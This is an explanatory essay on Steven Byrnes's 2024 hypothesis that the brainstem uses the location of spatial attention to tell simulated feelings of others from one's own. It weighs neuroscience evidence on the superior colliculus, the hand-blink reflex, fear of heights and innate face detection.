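# Steven Byrnes's 2024 hypothesis that spatial attention reveals empathetic simulation

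## The problem: how innate circuits could tell whose feeling is being represented

Steven Byrnes is a physicist who studies the brain for what it implies about the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the general abilities of a person. He believes that when we picture how another person feels, the thought produces a faint trace of that feeling in our own brain, and that innate circuits beneath the cortex react to the trace. Those circuits would need a way to tell a trace of another person's anger from a trace of our own. In an April 2024 blog post, *Spatial attention as a “tell” for empathetic simulation?*, Byrnes proposed that they could use the location of spatial attention, which would be centred somewhere in our own body when we think about our own feelings and in the other person's body when we think about theirs.

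Byrnes called the post half-baked when he published it, and by September 2024 he had added a note withdrawing its main claim. He still believed in the attention system it described, but no longer thought that the system reveals empathetic simulation. In November 2024 he published a different answer in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. The abandoned idea is still worth understanding, mainly because the question behind it remains. The 2026 preprint of the newer theory starts from the same model of the brain and faces the same difficulty.

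### Two subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts according to where their contents come from. The part he calls the Learning Subsystem (the cortex, striatum, amygdala, cerebellum and a few other areas) starts out with almost nothing specific in it and learns within a lifetime. It builds a world-model, the web of concepts a person uses to recognise a chair, follow a conversation or plan a trip. The other part, the Steering Subsystem, is mostly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and the genome lays out its circuits in advance. His chapter *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022) gives the example of a group of hypothalamic neurons that seems to run a fixed routine when the body is short of food: it produces a feeling of hunger, starts rewarding the cortex for finding food, reduces growth and fertility, and dulls pain.

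Routines of this kind underlie what Byrnes calls innate drives. He compares these drives to the reward function in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act in ways that earn more of a numerical reward. The reward function is the code that computes that reward. In the brain's version, pain counts as bad, eating when hungry counts as good, and everything a person comes to want comes directly or indirectly from such evaluations.

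Some of the drives are social, and Byrnes's main example is a drive to feel liked or admired. He thinks it is innate because children crave admiration very early, when it has no obvious benefit to them, and adults crave it even from people who can do nothing for them. He would be happier to learn that Tom Hanks secretly thinks well of him than that some obscure official does, even if the official were better placed to help him. Learning could explain some of these everyday observations, since small children have many chances to discover that approval brings rewards. Byrnes also cites firmer evidence from rodent studies, which trace innate social reactions to particular groups of hypothalamic neurons. He thinks it plausible that human social reactions work the same way.

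In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, another researcher calls Byrnes's two-part picture a remarkable synthesis of the neuroscience literature. That researcher had been arguing since 2016 that evolution probably gave the brain many specialised training signals, and so was already inclined to agree.

The comparison with a reward function also connects to Byrnes's interest in AI. *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), the series to which the chapter belongs, supposes that people will someday build AGI on principles of learning and cognition similar to the brain's. The programmers would then have to write a reward function, and Byrnes argues that no one knows how to write one that would make the AGI care whether people live or die. Human social instincts produce some such care, at least in most people, so he would like to know how they work, ideally in the form of readable pseudocode.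 He does not want to copy all of them. For example, he studies status-seeking but says he doesn't necessarily want it in an AGI. If AGI turns out to work on quite different principles, this motive weakens, but the neuroscience question remains.

### Concepts without labels

An innate circuit can respond to a thought only if the thought is converted into a signal the circuit can use. Byrnes proposes that thought assessors, which he calls short-term predictors in the November 2024 theory, convert thoughts into these signals. Each assessor is a learned predictor that takes whatever the cortex is currently representing as input and outputs one fixed kind of signal, such as "time to cringe". It learns when the Steering Subsystem sends it the correct signal after the fact.

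His simplest illustration is filial imprinting. A gosling fixes on a salient object that it sees between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, normally its mother but occasionally a boot or a box, and then follows it around. In Byrnes's sketch, a crude image detector in the gosling's brainstem fires at roughly mother-like shapes. During those few hours, each firing trains one particular thought assessor to respond strongly to whatever the gosling is looking at. Then the training stops permanently. The gosling has now learned what one specific mother looks like, and because the genome fixed the meaning of the assessor's output in advance, an innate circuit for staying close can use it. Byrnes offers this as practice in thinking with the model and admits that he hasn't read the imprinting literature deeply.

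Human social life is a harder case. Suppose an acquaintance named Rita makes a remark about politics that seems to imply she thinks Byrnes is stupid. The remark is supposed to engage his drive to feel liked. But everything that makes it an insult (who Rita is, what politics is, what a sentence can imply without stating) exists in his brain only as learned patterns of firing. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* likens the contents of the cortex to unlabelled entries such as “pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184”. The symbol grounding problem, as Byrnes uses the term, is how a circuit specified by the genome comes to respond to the right entry.

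The genome can't wire the Rita patterns to the circuit, because those patterns did not exist until he met her. A learning algorithm can't find the connection by itself either, because it needs right answers to learn from. The gosling's image detector supplies those answers, but it is hard to imagine a comparable detector for veiled contempt. Byrnes concedes that one could avoid the problem by giving up the claim that the cortex learns its concepts from scratch, but he has other reasons for the claim and keeps it.

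### Transient empathetic simulation

Byrnes's own approach relies on the overlap between concepts. Over a lifetime, the thought assessor for cringing learns that the cortical pattern for a punch landing in one's own stomach calls for a cringe. When a person watches someone else get punched, the pattern for "his stomach" differs from the pattern for "my stomach", but the two presumably have a lot in common. The assessor should therefore send down a cringe signal that is weaker than usual but still above zero. Byrnes calls this fast, involuntary activation of a feeling that one attributes to someone else a transient empathetic simulation. It lasts a fraction of a second.

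The faint signal, if it exists, would arrive in a form that innate circuits can already use, so no one would have to label the concept of another person's pain. Byrnes imagines circuits that combine the signal with the onlooker's current state, how much the onlooker likes or admires the other person, and brainstem cues that a human being is in view. These circuits could produce a reward, a new feeling, or a correct answer for training another thought assessor.

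Transient empathetic simulation differs from empathy in the everyday sense, which often takes effort and at least a second or two. Byrnes explains everyday empathy as a simulation strong and lasting enough that the Steering Subsystem follows it, until the onlooker's own feelings match the other person's. Someone who feels a friend's misery this way wants it to end, so they are motivated to help, or perhaps to shut the friend out, as in compassion fatigue. A transient simulation leaves the onlooker's own state in place, and the reaction to it can be kind or cruel. In schadenfreude, briefly simulating someone else's unhappiness produces pleasure, and in envy, briefly simulating their happiness produces displeasure. Byrnes adds that when he is angry, noticing that the other person feels happy and calm sometimes makes him angrier.

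Schadenfreude is now a safer example than envy, because in a later revision of the chapter Byrnes doubted that envy is a social instinct. A child who wants juice may feel the same frustration at an empty shop shelf as at a playmate's juice box. If so, the child doesn't need to simulate the playmate to feel it.

Byrnes gives four reasons in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* for thinking that social instincts depend on these signals. First, he notices by introspection that he feels pride most sharply at the moment when he imagines a friend being impressed, and guilt at the moment when he imagines a friend's disappointment. Second, he argues that, given the rest of his model, the signals would arise automatically, so evolution would have had them available. Third, he can think of no other way to build most social instincts under that model. Fourth, he believed he was converging on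 a worked example, the drive to feel liked, though he still had some work to do.

None of these is an experiment, and the middle two depend on the assumption that the cortex learns from scratch. In the comments, a reader suggested that substantial hardcoded circuitry might produce the feeling without overlapping concepts. Byrnes answered that overlap was the only option he could see that fits with learning from scratch, and that he would have to throw out that model if no plausible explanation of social instincts fit it. The argument by elimination therefore gives little reason to accept his conclusion to someone who doubts the model on other grounds.

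### The detection problem

Suppose the signals do exist. In the example from *Spatial attention as a “tell” for empathetic simulation?*, Zoe is yelling at Byrnes. He looks at her and, for a fraction of a second, mentally simulates her anger. This sends a weak anger signal to his hypothalamus and brainstem, mainly through the amygdala. Imagining that he might feel angry in the future sends a weak anger signal there too. Zoe's anger should be able to trigger a specifically social response, perhaps anger back at her, depending on the circuit's other inputs, but the thought of his own future anger should not. So far, the model includes nothing that marks whose anger each signal represents.

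Imagined future anger is not the only thing the circuits could confuse with a simulation of another person. The cortex also uses its world-model to remember, consider plans and perceive the present, and any of these can involve anger. A person may recall last month's quarrel, consider sending a furious email, or notice being cross. The detection problem is how the Steering Subsystem could distinguish an anger signal that comes from simulating another person from one with any of these other origins. To fit the rest of the model, a solution can use only information that reaches the hypothalamus and brainstem in a form the genome could provide for, so the learned concept "Zoe" doesn't help, for the same reason that "Rita" didn't. Without some such mechanism, reactions could sometimes be misplaced, and ordinary learning might erase the empathetic signal altogether.

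The detection problem arises only if the brain represents other people's feelings with the same machinery as one's own, because otherwise there are no mixed signals to sort out. In an online exchange with Byrnes, one reader reported that his social reactions did not seem to pass through the part of his world-model that predicts his own emotions. They seemed to come from a separate part that models other people, and to respond more to what people do than to what they feel. Byrnes replied that if Alice stole his kettle and burned her fingers on it, the thought would please him even if she were alone at the time and never saw another human being again. This is a decent argument that people react to what others feel and not only to how they behave, but it doesn't settle whether the brain uses shared machinery to represent Alice's pain.

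### From 2019 to the 2022 chapter

Byrnes recalls mentioning this problem in his second post on neuroscience, maybe within the first 50 hours of trying to teach himself the subject. In that 2019 post, he asked how specific human instincts could coexist with a neocortex that runs one general learning algorithm throughout. His example was a person's indignation at getting one cookie while Alice gets two. He speculated that the cortex first learns to predict its owner's emotions and then reuses the same model to predict other people's. Innate circuits would then receive signals about both the one cookie and Alice's greater happiness, and the combination would trigger jealousy. (He placed those circuits in the amygdala, and later corrected this to the hypothalamus and brainstem.) The last step required the brain to learn, "somehow", the difference between running the model in the first person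 and running it on someone else's behalf. How the brain could learn this is the detection problem, and he did not explain it further in the post.

A short, informal talk from October 2020, *“Little glimpses of empathy” as the foundation for social emotions*, gave the signals a central role under an earlier name. Rita appears there too, winning a trophy that Byrnes did not win. In a more developed example, someone who is hurt and scared tells a friend, Bob, about it, and Bob laughs. Byrnes suggested that recognising the sound as laughter involves feeling a little of the playful mood that goes with laughing, and that this feeling, coming in the middle of pain and fear, is the most direct cause of the crushed or furious feeling that follows. The circuit responsible would react to a simulated playful feeling "along with some other signals and context". Byrnes did not explain how it would identify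 the feeling as simulated, and he said he was hazy about what the other signals might be. He presented the account as brainstorming and warned that introspection alone could neither prove nor disprove it.

The April 2022 chapter is much fuller, but its March 2025 text covers the detection problem only in a footnote. Byrnes acknowledges there that the Steering Subsystem needs some way to distinguish a transient empathetic simulation from, for instance, the passing feeling that comes with thinking through a possible action. His preferred theory is that a special thought assessor learns to fire when one is attending to another human, using innate sensory cues of a human presence as its training signal. Both of his 2024 proposals use a similar signal, so it would be useful to know when he wrote this. The changelog records other revisions, including the switch to the term "transient empathetic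 simulation" by July 2024, but has no entry for this footnote. Byrnes may have had the idea in 2022 or added it later. In a February 2023 comment, he wrote that the brain probably has some mechanism for detecting empathetic simulations but that he was not sure what it was, which suggests that if he already had the idea, he did not give it much weight.

By April 2024 Byrnes had been stuck for four and a half years and, by his own estimate, had written about his confusion dozens of times. The hypothesis he then described as his first "decently-plausible" one used the location in the space around the body where attention is centred at a given moment, which is information the brainstem might well have for other reasons.

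## A centre of spatial attention maintained by the brainstem

*Spatial attention as a “tell” for empathetic simulation?* starts from the premise that the brainstem tracks, from moment to moment, where a person's attention is centred in the three-dimensional space around them. Byrnes believes the genome builds this variable directly into the brainstem's circuits. If so, innate circuits could use it without first interpreting a learned concept such as "Zoe".

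In vision, the centre of attention is usually whatever the eyes are pointing at (overt attention), but people can also attend to something to one side without looking at it (covert attention). Byrnes thinks attention has a location even when the eyes are shut. When you think about an itch, your attention is at the itch, and when you listen to someone talking behind you, it is somewhere behind your back. The voice example is hard to check against research because, as Cocchini, Müllensiefen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Back and front peripersonal space*, scientists know very little about how the brain represents the space behind the body.

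Byrnes also claims that picking up a cup is very difficult unless attention is centred on the cup. He expects many people to object that they do this while attending to something else. He answers that attention can jump several times a second, so it may shift to the cup just often enough to correct the hand's course without the person noticing. He admits that he could be wrong and isn't sure how to settle the question.

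In Byrnes's model, the brainstem sends the current location of the centre of attention to the cortex as a kind of sensory input, which is why we can be aware of where our attention is. The cortex sends commands back, which gives us some voluntary control. One route for these commands runs from the frontal eye fields, a region of the cortex that helps direct the eyes, to the superior colliculus in the midbrain. A loud enough noise or a sharp enough pain can override the commands.

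In August 2024 Byrnes added a note saying he should perhaps have written "local spatial attention" throughout. He meant the system people use to turn towards things, grab them and flinch from them. He thinks finding one's way across a town uses a different system, though the two may interact.

The premise combines three claims that need different evidence: that the brainstem helps to control spatial attention, that it represents the centre of attention as a point in three dimensions, and that this representation is innate. Byrnes's hypothesis depends on all three. A map of directions alone could not distinguish attention to one's own raised hand from attention to a person standing behind it, and an innate circuit needs a signal whose meaning doesn't depend on learning. Byrnes called the premise "a really solid working hypothesis", which seems too generous because only the first claim has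 strong support.

### Orienting and the colliculi

When a light flashes or something looms nearby, the eyes and head turn towards it automatically. Byrnes takes this reflex, which is carried out by the neighbouring superior and inferior colliculi, as his first piece of evidence. But turning towards something requires only its direction. *The Superior Colliculus/Tectum* (Farrow, Isa and colleagues, 2019) describes sensory and motor maps that line up across the two-dimensional layers of the superior colliculus. Its cells specify the size and direction of the coming gaze shift, which van Opstal treats as well established in *Neural encoding of instantaneous kinematics of eye-head gaze shifts* (2023).

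Byrnes says he is confused about how the colliculus would encode distance, but he expects it to do so because the reflex as a whole seems to depend on distance. If a sudden noise is very close, you may pull your head back as well as turn it, and your eyes may start adjusting for a near object while they are still rotating.

The midbrain contains cells that carry information about distance. To look at something near, the eyes turn inward (vergence) and the lenses change focus (accommodation). *An Anatomic Characterization of the Midbrain Near Response Neurons* describes earlier recordings of cells whose firing tracked vergence, accommodation or both. These cells lie just above or beside the nucleus that drives most of the eye muscles. Stimulating the area electrically made the eyes converge and the lenses refocus. Van Horn, Waitzman and Cullen reported in 2013 that some cells at the front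 of the monkey colliculus also change their firing with vergence.

The brainstem has access to both direction and distance, and a circuit could in principle combine them. But these cells signal where the eyes are converging, so they would not give the distance to an itch, to a voice behind one's back or to an object one is attending to covertly. Commands from the cortex may also keep depth and direction somewhat separate. *Differentiation between Vergence and Saccadic Functional Activity* reviews monkey recordings in which vergence cells in the frontal eye fields sat next to the cells for rapid gaze shifts, and 28 of 34 vergence cells did not significantly change their activity when both eyes moved in the same direction. Several groups of cells could still jointly represent a single point in space, but these recordings can be explained without assuming that they do.

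There is much better evidence that the colliculus affects attention as well as eye movements. Lee Lovejoy and Richard Krauzlis temporarily inactivated part of it in monkeys and found that the animals became worse at picking out, without moving their eyes, the signal relevant to a visual judgment. In a Salk Institute account of the work (2010), Lovejoy compares the result to neglect, a common condition after right-hemisphere strokes in which people fail to notice objects or people on one side, usually the left. Krauzlis concluded that choosing what to attend to depends on old brainstem structures as well as on the neocortex and thalamus.

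When a reader asked Byrnes about neglect, he replied that it comes from damage to the cortex, which would presumably leave the brainstem's attention system intact. If so, that system alone is not enough to bring a patient's attention reliably to the left.

### The hand-blink reflex

Byrnes's second piece of evidence is a blink reflex that is stronger when the hand is close to the face. A strong electrical pulse to a nerve at the wrist makes many people blink about 45 milliseconds later, through a circuit that lies entirely in the brainstem. Byrnes infers that the brainstem always tracks where the parts of the body are, and that it moves attention to the location of any salient touch.

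Sambo, Liang and colleagues (2012), in *Defensive peripersonal space*, established the position effect by recording from the muscle that closes the eye. On average, the response roughly doubled when the hand was near the face. It grew whether participants moved the arm or turned the head with the arm still, so the distance between hand and face mattered more than the arm's posture. Closing the eyes made little difference. The hand's position had no effect on the blink that followed a pulse to a nerve above the eye, or on an early brain response to the pulse at the wrist. The route from the hand to the blink was therefore selectively primed, which the researchers attributed to higher areas of the cortex that work out where a touch is in external space.

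Later experiments strengthened that attribution, which is a problem for Byrnes. Sambo, Forster and colleagues (2012), in *To Blink or Not to Blink*, tested ten people who reliably showed the reflex, with one hand either near the knee or about 4 centimetres from the face. When either hand might receive the pulse, bringing one hand near the face increased the blink in response to pulses on that hand by 68% and on the other hand by 38%. When participants knew that only the far hand would receive pulses, the position of the other hand made no difference. In another experiment, the near position normally increased the blink by about 101%, but by only 4% when a thin wooden panel stood between the hand and the face.

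The reflex also depends on which way the hand is moving. In *The blink reflex magnitude is continuously adjusted*, Wallwork, Talbot and colleagues (2016) had 20 people move one hand back and forth while a tracking device triggered pulses at set distances. The blink was weaker at 40 centimetres than at 13 when the hand was moving away from the face, but equally strong at both distances when it was moving towards the face. Wallwork and colleagues too think the cortex adjusts the brainstem circuit.

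The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. *Prepulse inhibition vs cognitive modulation of the hand-blink reflex* reports an increase of about 50%. Most studies exclude people who barely respond. Bufacchi, Somervail and colleagues (2026) report in *A Robust Approach to Quantify Nocifensive Blink Reflex Responsiveness* that studies have classed between 20% and 50% of participants as non-responders. They analysed 100 people and found no natural dividing line between responders and non-responders.

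The simplest reading of these results is that the cortex calculates where the hand is and strengthens or weakens a brainstem reflex accordingly. The brainstem would then need no spatial map of its own. The researchers inferred the cortex's role mostly from muscle recordings, so the brainstem may do some of the spatial calculation, with the cortex only controlling when it is used. Byrnes offered the reflex as evidence for his premise, but on these results it is only compatible with the premise.

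The finding partly helps Byrnes's hypothesis, because the cortex can apparently deliver the result of a spatial calculation in a form that an innate reflex can use. The hypothesis may only require that the brainstem receive the location of attention, even if the cortex does most of the computation.

### Fear of heights

Byrnes's third piece of evidence is fear of heights. He proposes that an innate circuit might raise the heart rate and produce a tingling sensation when attention is far away and almost directly below. He is not sure how fear of heights could realistically work without a three-dimensional attention system. The example stretches the word "local", since the relevant point may be 50 metres down, too far away to grab or flinch from.

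People might instead learn to fear falling because falls hurt. Byrnes objects that people fear a 50-metre drop more than a 1-metre drop even if they have fallen 1 metre many times and never fallen 50. He thinks a learning algorithm trained on those falls would presumably produce the opposite pattern. But a child who has found that falling off a table hurts more than falling off a step could extrapolate to a cliff, and people also learn about cliffs from others. Byrnes's recollection that baby birds fear heights before they leave the nest would be better evidence that the fear is innate, although he cites no study for it.

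Readers suggested other innate triggers. One pointed to visual parallax, the way nearby objects shift in view when the head moves. High up, the ground is too far away to shift noticeably, so vision might no longer match the other senses involved in balance. Byrnes replied that looking at clouds or distant mountains doesn't produce the feeling, and that he thinks blind people can be scared of heights too. Another reader proposed that the trigger occurs when the vestibular system of the inner ear detects that the head is tilted down while vision detects depth. This reader suggested tests such as closing one eye, wearing a lens that forces the eye to focus close up, or asking people blind from birth what they feel near an edge.

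Byrnes answered that he would expect to feel the fear on an opaque bridge over a chasm, especially if the wood was cracking, or near the edge of a roof from which he couldn't see down. His rule covers these cases because the cortex can direct attention to a drop that is out of sight. He granted that the brain might start with a crude "looking down" signal and learn to generalise from it, but said, without elaborating, that the details of this explanation don't work. It is hard to see why he rules it out, since his own account of how goslings imprint has the same structure.

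Infants seem to offer a cleaner test, and Byrnes added crawling babies to his evidence after a reader mentioned them. The classic experiment is the visual cliff, which Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk described in 1960. They placed infants aged 6 to 14 months on a board across a sheet of glass, with a patterned surface just under the glass on one side and far below it on the other. Of the 36 infants, 27 left the board. All 27 crawled onto the shallow side at least once, and only three crawled onto the deep side. Chicks less than a day old also avoided the deep side, so in some species the avoidance needs little or no experience of falling.

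But avoiding a drop is different from being afraid of it. Karen Adolph, Kari Kretch and Vanessa LoBue argued in *Fear of Heights in Infants?* (2014) that researchers had confused the two. Infants who stop at an edge often seem content, and may explore it or look for another way down. On this account, they avoid the drop because they perceive that they can't get down safely, and they have to learn what they can do in each new posture. An experienced crawler who stops at a drop may walk straight over one a few weeks later, as a new walker. If this is right, the visual cliff is weak evidence for a rule whose outputs are a racing heart and a tingle. Even an innate fear of drops would not require a centre of attention, because a detector for depth below the body might be enough.

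### Whether the centre is innate

The superior colliculus has a counterpart in other vertebrates, the tectum. In the title of their 2021 review, Isa, Marquez-Legorreta and colleagues call the structure "the vertebrate solution for spatial sensory integration". Because it is so widely shared, it is plausible that the genome lays out at least a map of directions.

The evidence on depth is less favourable. *Saccade-Related Activity in Superior Colliculus Predicts Eye Choice for Goal-Directed Saccades* discusses monkeys that grew up without normal binocular vision. Some midbrain cells that would normally track vergence instead fired according to which eye was viewing the target. The proposed explanation is that altered signals from the visual cortex change how the brainstem cells develop. This doesn't rule out an innate depth signal, since innate wiring can also need normal experience to mature,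 but it suggests that the signal isn't fixed independently of the cortex.

Training also affects the hand-blink reflex. *Defensive peripersonal space is modified by a learnt protective posture* (Biggio, Bisio and colleagues, 2019) compared 13 boxers with 13 people who had never boxed. The boxers did not show the usual increase in the reflex when they held a hand still near the face, and the suppression was greater in those who had boxed for longer. Boxers learn to use their hands as a guard, so a hand near the face may come to signal protection.

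There is direct evidence of three-dimensional coding in the cortex. *Fix Your Eyes in the Space You Could Reach* describes neurons in the parietal cortex of monkeys that fixated on lights at various distances and directions. The neurons tended to respond most strongly when the monkeys looked at points within arm's reach. If the full three-dimensional centre of attention exists only in the cortex, then on Byrnes's model it is a learned representation, and innate circuits would need some way of interpreting it, as they do with "Rita".

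Byrnes kept relying on local spatial attention after he dropped the main claim. In autumn 2024 he published *Intuitive self-models*, a series about the models people form of their own minds. In its third post, *The Active Self*, he treats it as undisputed that when he thinks about his coffee cup, his attention is over on the table. But thoughts about his own awareness of the cup usually involve what he calls the Active Self, the thing that seems to do a person's wanting and deciding, and most of his readers feel that this thing is in the head.

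Elsewhere in the series he imagines someone rubbing his foot. The sensation draws his attention to the foot, but when he reflects on feeling it, his attention moves to his head and the sensation weakens. He suggests that some experienced meditators lose the sense of an Active Self, and so can reflect on a sensation while their attention stays there. That might be why they describe such sensations as more vivid. In the final post, *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, he calls the April hypothesis wrong but does not retract his claim about the attention system. His explanations in the series require attention to have a location, but they would work just as well if the cortex kept track of that location.

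## From the location of attention to the feelings of another person

If the brainstem receives the location of attention, an innate circuit could compare that location with the position of the body. Byrnes builds on this comparison in *Spatial attention as a “tell” for empathetic simulation?*, where he gives two versions of his hypothesis. Version 1 is a short argument:

1. When you briefly attend to your own feelings, your attention is somewhere in your own body.
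2. When you briefly attend to Zoe's anger, your attention is somewhere in Zoe's body.
3. The brainstem knows where your body is, and the cortex sends it commands about where to put attention.
4. So if an anger signal arrives while attention is away from your body, the brainstem can infer that you are simulating someone else, and not remembering, planning or perceiving something about yourself.

### Where people locate themselves

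Byrnes says that the place in the first premise is very often the head in modern Western culture, but that this varies between cultures. He quotes the theatre teacher Keith Johnstone, who writes in *Impro* that the Greeks and Romans placed themselves in the chest and the Japanese a little below the navel. Johnstone also describes acting exercises in which students move this imaginary centre around and seem to acquire a new personality. Byrnes wonders whether this is related to his hypothesis but leaves the question open.

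Version 1 doesn't depend on whether people choose the head, the chest or the belly, since all of them are inside the body. But Johnstone also writes that the people he calls Witla Indians place themselves in the whole body and even outside it. If that were literally true of their attention to their own feelings, the first premise would fail for them.

Researchers have found less variation than Johnstone suggests. In *Point zero*, Ferri and colleagues (2008) used a structured interview to ask volunteers where they perceive things from. Eighty-three percent confidently chose a point inside the head, midway behind the eyes, and blind and non-Western participants gave the same answer. But Alsmith and Longo (2014) point out in *Where exactly am I?* that the interview did not allow people to name more than one place. They asked ten people to stop a rotating pointer when it was aimed "directly at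 you". Participants mostly chose the upper face or the upper torso, depending on which the pointer reached first.

People sometimes locate themselves outside their bodies. *Self-Regulation of Seat of Attention Into Various Attentional Stances* (Hartelius, Likova and Tyler, 2022) describes a virtual-reality study in which 17.9% of participants pointed to a spot above their heads. The effect disappeared when participants marked the place on a picture of a body instead, so the unfamiliar setting may have caused it.

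Most of these studies test something slightly different from Byrnes's premise. Hartelius and colleagues distinguish between the seat of attention, which is where a person seems to be attending from, and its target, which is what they are attending to. When someone admires a mountain, the target is the mountain, but the seat may feel as if it is behind their eyes. The interviews and pointing tasks are about the seat, while Byrnes's premise is about the target when a person attends to their own feeling.

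Research on where people feel emotions is more relevant. Davey, Halberstadt and Bell (2021), in *Where is emotional feeling felt in the body?*, reviewed ten publications and found that people most consistently reported feeling emotions in the head, throat and chest. They urge caution, partly because few of the studies took direct physiological measurements and none limited reports to the first moments of an emotion. The lack of reports limited to those first moments matters here because a transient simulation lasts only a fraction of a second. Still, the first premise looks plausible for most people in ordinary conditions.

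### Locating other people's minds

The second premise has some theoretical support. Graziano and Kastner (2011), in *Human consciousness and its relationship to social neuroscience*, argue that perceiving another mind includes perceiving where it is. In their example, Abel watches Bill look at a coffee cup. Abel's brain represents that awareness is present, that it comes from Bill, and that it is directed at the cup. When Abel looks at the cup himself, the same machinery places the awareness inside Abel. They think the spooky feeling that someone is staring at you from behind is an unusually pure case of this, because you perceive a mind at a rough location with almost no other information.

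This theory is about awareness in general. Graziano (2019) argues in *Attributing Awareness to Others* that the brain's simplified picture of its own attention leaves out nearly all physical details but keeps a general location inside the body. Graziano and Kastner, like Byrnes, think that the brain uses shared machinery to represent one's own mind and other people's, and that it assigns each mind a location.

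But Abel's model of Bill could include a location without Abel's own attention being centred there. The location could be one more learned fact in the cortex, which innate circuits could not read. The model also contains two locations, Bill's and the cup's. If Bill is annoyed that his coffee is cold, Abel might simulate the annoyance while attending to the cup rather than to Bill. Version 1 would still give the right answer, since the cup isn't part of Abel's body, but the second premise would be false. Graziano and Kastner themselves say that none of the evidence they discuss is conclusive.

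### The is-a-person flag

Byrnes was not satisfied with version 1 because your reaction to Zoe's anger should depend on whether you love her, despise her or don't care about her. Version 2 therefore adds a second signal, the is-a-person flag.

Byrnes believes the brainstem has several crude, innate detectors for people. He is confident about one for faces and strongly presumes others for voices and for human-like movement such as walking. They make mistakes, which would explain why a mannequin or an animatronic puppet can eerily seem like a person. When a detector fires, the brainstem moves attention to the apparent person and raises the flag, meaning it activates a particular set of neurons. Byrnes does not know which ones.

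The flag also serves as a training signal. Each time it goes up, a thought assessor learns a little more about what the cortex represents when a person is present. Eventually the assessor can raise the flag when you think about someone who isn't there. This resembles Byrnes's account of the gosling, in which a crude detector trains a learned predictor, except that the training does not have to stop after a few hours.

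For the face detector, Byrnes cites Morton and Johnson's *CONSPEC and CONLERN* (1991). They describe an experiment on 24 babies less than an hour old (37 minutes on average). An experimenter slowly moved white, head-shaped cards past each baby without knowing which card she was holding. The babies' eyes followed a simple drawn face through 48 degrees on average, a scrambled face through 40 degrees and a blank card through 21. Morton and Johnson concluded that babies are born with some information about the structure of faces, which they call CONSPEC. At about two months, a separate learning mechanism, CONLERN, starts to influence where babies look.

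Later work supports the claim that some face detection is innate. Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2024), in *Face detection mechanisms*, report that newly hatched chicks and tortoises prefer face-like patterns before they have seen any faces. In inexperienced chicks, they also recorded neurons that responded strongly to such patterns and much less to inverted ones. The location of the innate detector is less clear. Electrical recordings from human babies one to four days old suggest that their responses to faces come partly from the cortex, though the cortex may only be relaying signals from deeper structures.

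The superior colliculus is an obvious candidate, and Le, Le and colleagues (2020), in *A Prototypical Template for Rapid Face Detection*, suggested that it might contain an innate detector. Yu, Katz and colleagues (2023), in *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus*, recorded from 222 collicular neurons in two adult macaques. They showed the monkeys images of faces, bodies, hands, fruit and vegetables, and manufactured objects, matched for contrast, size and other simple features. The neurons began to favour faces within 50 milliseconds, or 40 in the version that Krauzlis and colleagues (2024) published. Object- and face-selective areas of the cortex usually take 80 to 100 milliseconds.

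This detector depends on the cortex, though it otherwise looks like the one Byrnes needs. When Yu and colleagues temporarily silenced the relay that carries signals from the eye to the visual cortex, the colliculus almost stopped responding to images, and its preference for faces disappeared. Katz, Yu and Krauzlis (2026), in *Visual activity in primate superior colliculus requires geniculostriate input*, measured a 98% drop in visual responses. The cells still fired normally when the eyes moved, so the procedure had not shut them down. Silencing the primary visual cortex had a similar effect when the silenced patch covered the whole image.

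These results are awkward for Byrnes because he thinks the cortex learns its contents from scratch, but they don't rule out his detector. Yu and colleagues modeled early visual cortex with simple filters for edges and stripes, and the model's output was enough to tell faces from other objects about 80% of the time. The colliculus may therefore need only basic visual features, not a learned concept of a face. Most learning from the flag might also happen early in life, when the wiring could work differently. Vlad Ayzenberg, a neuroscientist who did not take part in the research, says in The Transmitter's *Newly found circuit through visual cortex powers first look at faces* that the same result in newborn monkeys would settle the debate about development.

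### Version 2 and the absent Zoe

Byrnes makes the problem harder by supposing that Zoe is not in the room and that you are imagining a future meeting with her. You have two thoughts within a fraction of a second of each other. In one you simulate how Zoe feels, and in the other you think about her from your own point of view.

| Thought | Centre of attention | Is-a-person flag | What the feeling signal conveys |
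|---|---|---|---|
| Simulating Zoe | Where you imagine Zoe | Off | How Zoe feels, such as angry |
| Thinking about Zoe from your own viewpoint | The same place | On | How you feel about Zoe, such as affectionate |

The brainstem uses the shared location to identify the two thoughts as being about the same person, and the flag to distinguish one thought from the other. A circuit could then combine the two feelings and react differently to anger from someone you love and anger from someone you hate. It would have to store the first location briefly to match it with the second. Byrnes is not sure where you would place Zoe when she is absent, but suggests you might imagine her vaguely in front of you.

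The weak point is the "off" in the first row. The thought assessor has learned to fire in response to thoughts about people, and simulating Zoe seems to be a thought about a person. Byrnes does not explain why this thought would leave the flag off.

Byrnes could say that simulated anger resembles your own anger, which you have often felt when alone, so it doesn't reliably predict that someone is there. But this would only weaken the flag. He could also say that when you simulate Zoe, you take her point of view and so leave out her face and voice. But the simulation must still contain enough information about Zoe to send your attention to where she is, and the assessor could use the same information.

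Zoe's presence may make the problem worse. If she is yelling in front of you, the face and voice detectors raise the flag whatever you are thinking. The assessor would then learn that simulations of her anger go with the flag too, because you have them while she is there. A circuit could ignore the detectors and use only the assessor's output, but that wouldn't stop the assessor from learning the wrong association. Perhaps the brain avoids this, for example by briefly lowering the flag during each simulation. Otherwise, version 2 assumes much of what it was supposed to explain, because something must already distinguish simulations from other thoughts about people.

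### Hard cases

Byrnes applies the two versions only to Zoe, so the verdicts on the following cases are inferences from his rules.

Suppose your laptop breaks down on the other side of the room and you glare at it. You are angry, and your attention is on the laptop, away from your body. Version 1 would wrongly classify this as a simulation of someone else's anger. The first premise may be true, but it applies only when you attend to the anger itself, and angry people usually attend to whatever made them angry. Version 2 handles this case better because it checks for a second thought at the same place with the flag up, and the laptop should not provide one unless you have started treating it as a person.

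Version 1 has the same problem with your own anger at Zoe, which it attributes to her. In version 2, the thought of Zoe raises the flag, so the brainstem correctly treats the anger as your feeling about her. But if Zoe is angry too, the two anger signals have the same location and differ only in the flag, so the brainstem can tell them apart only if the flag goes down during the simulation.

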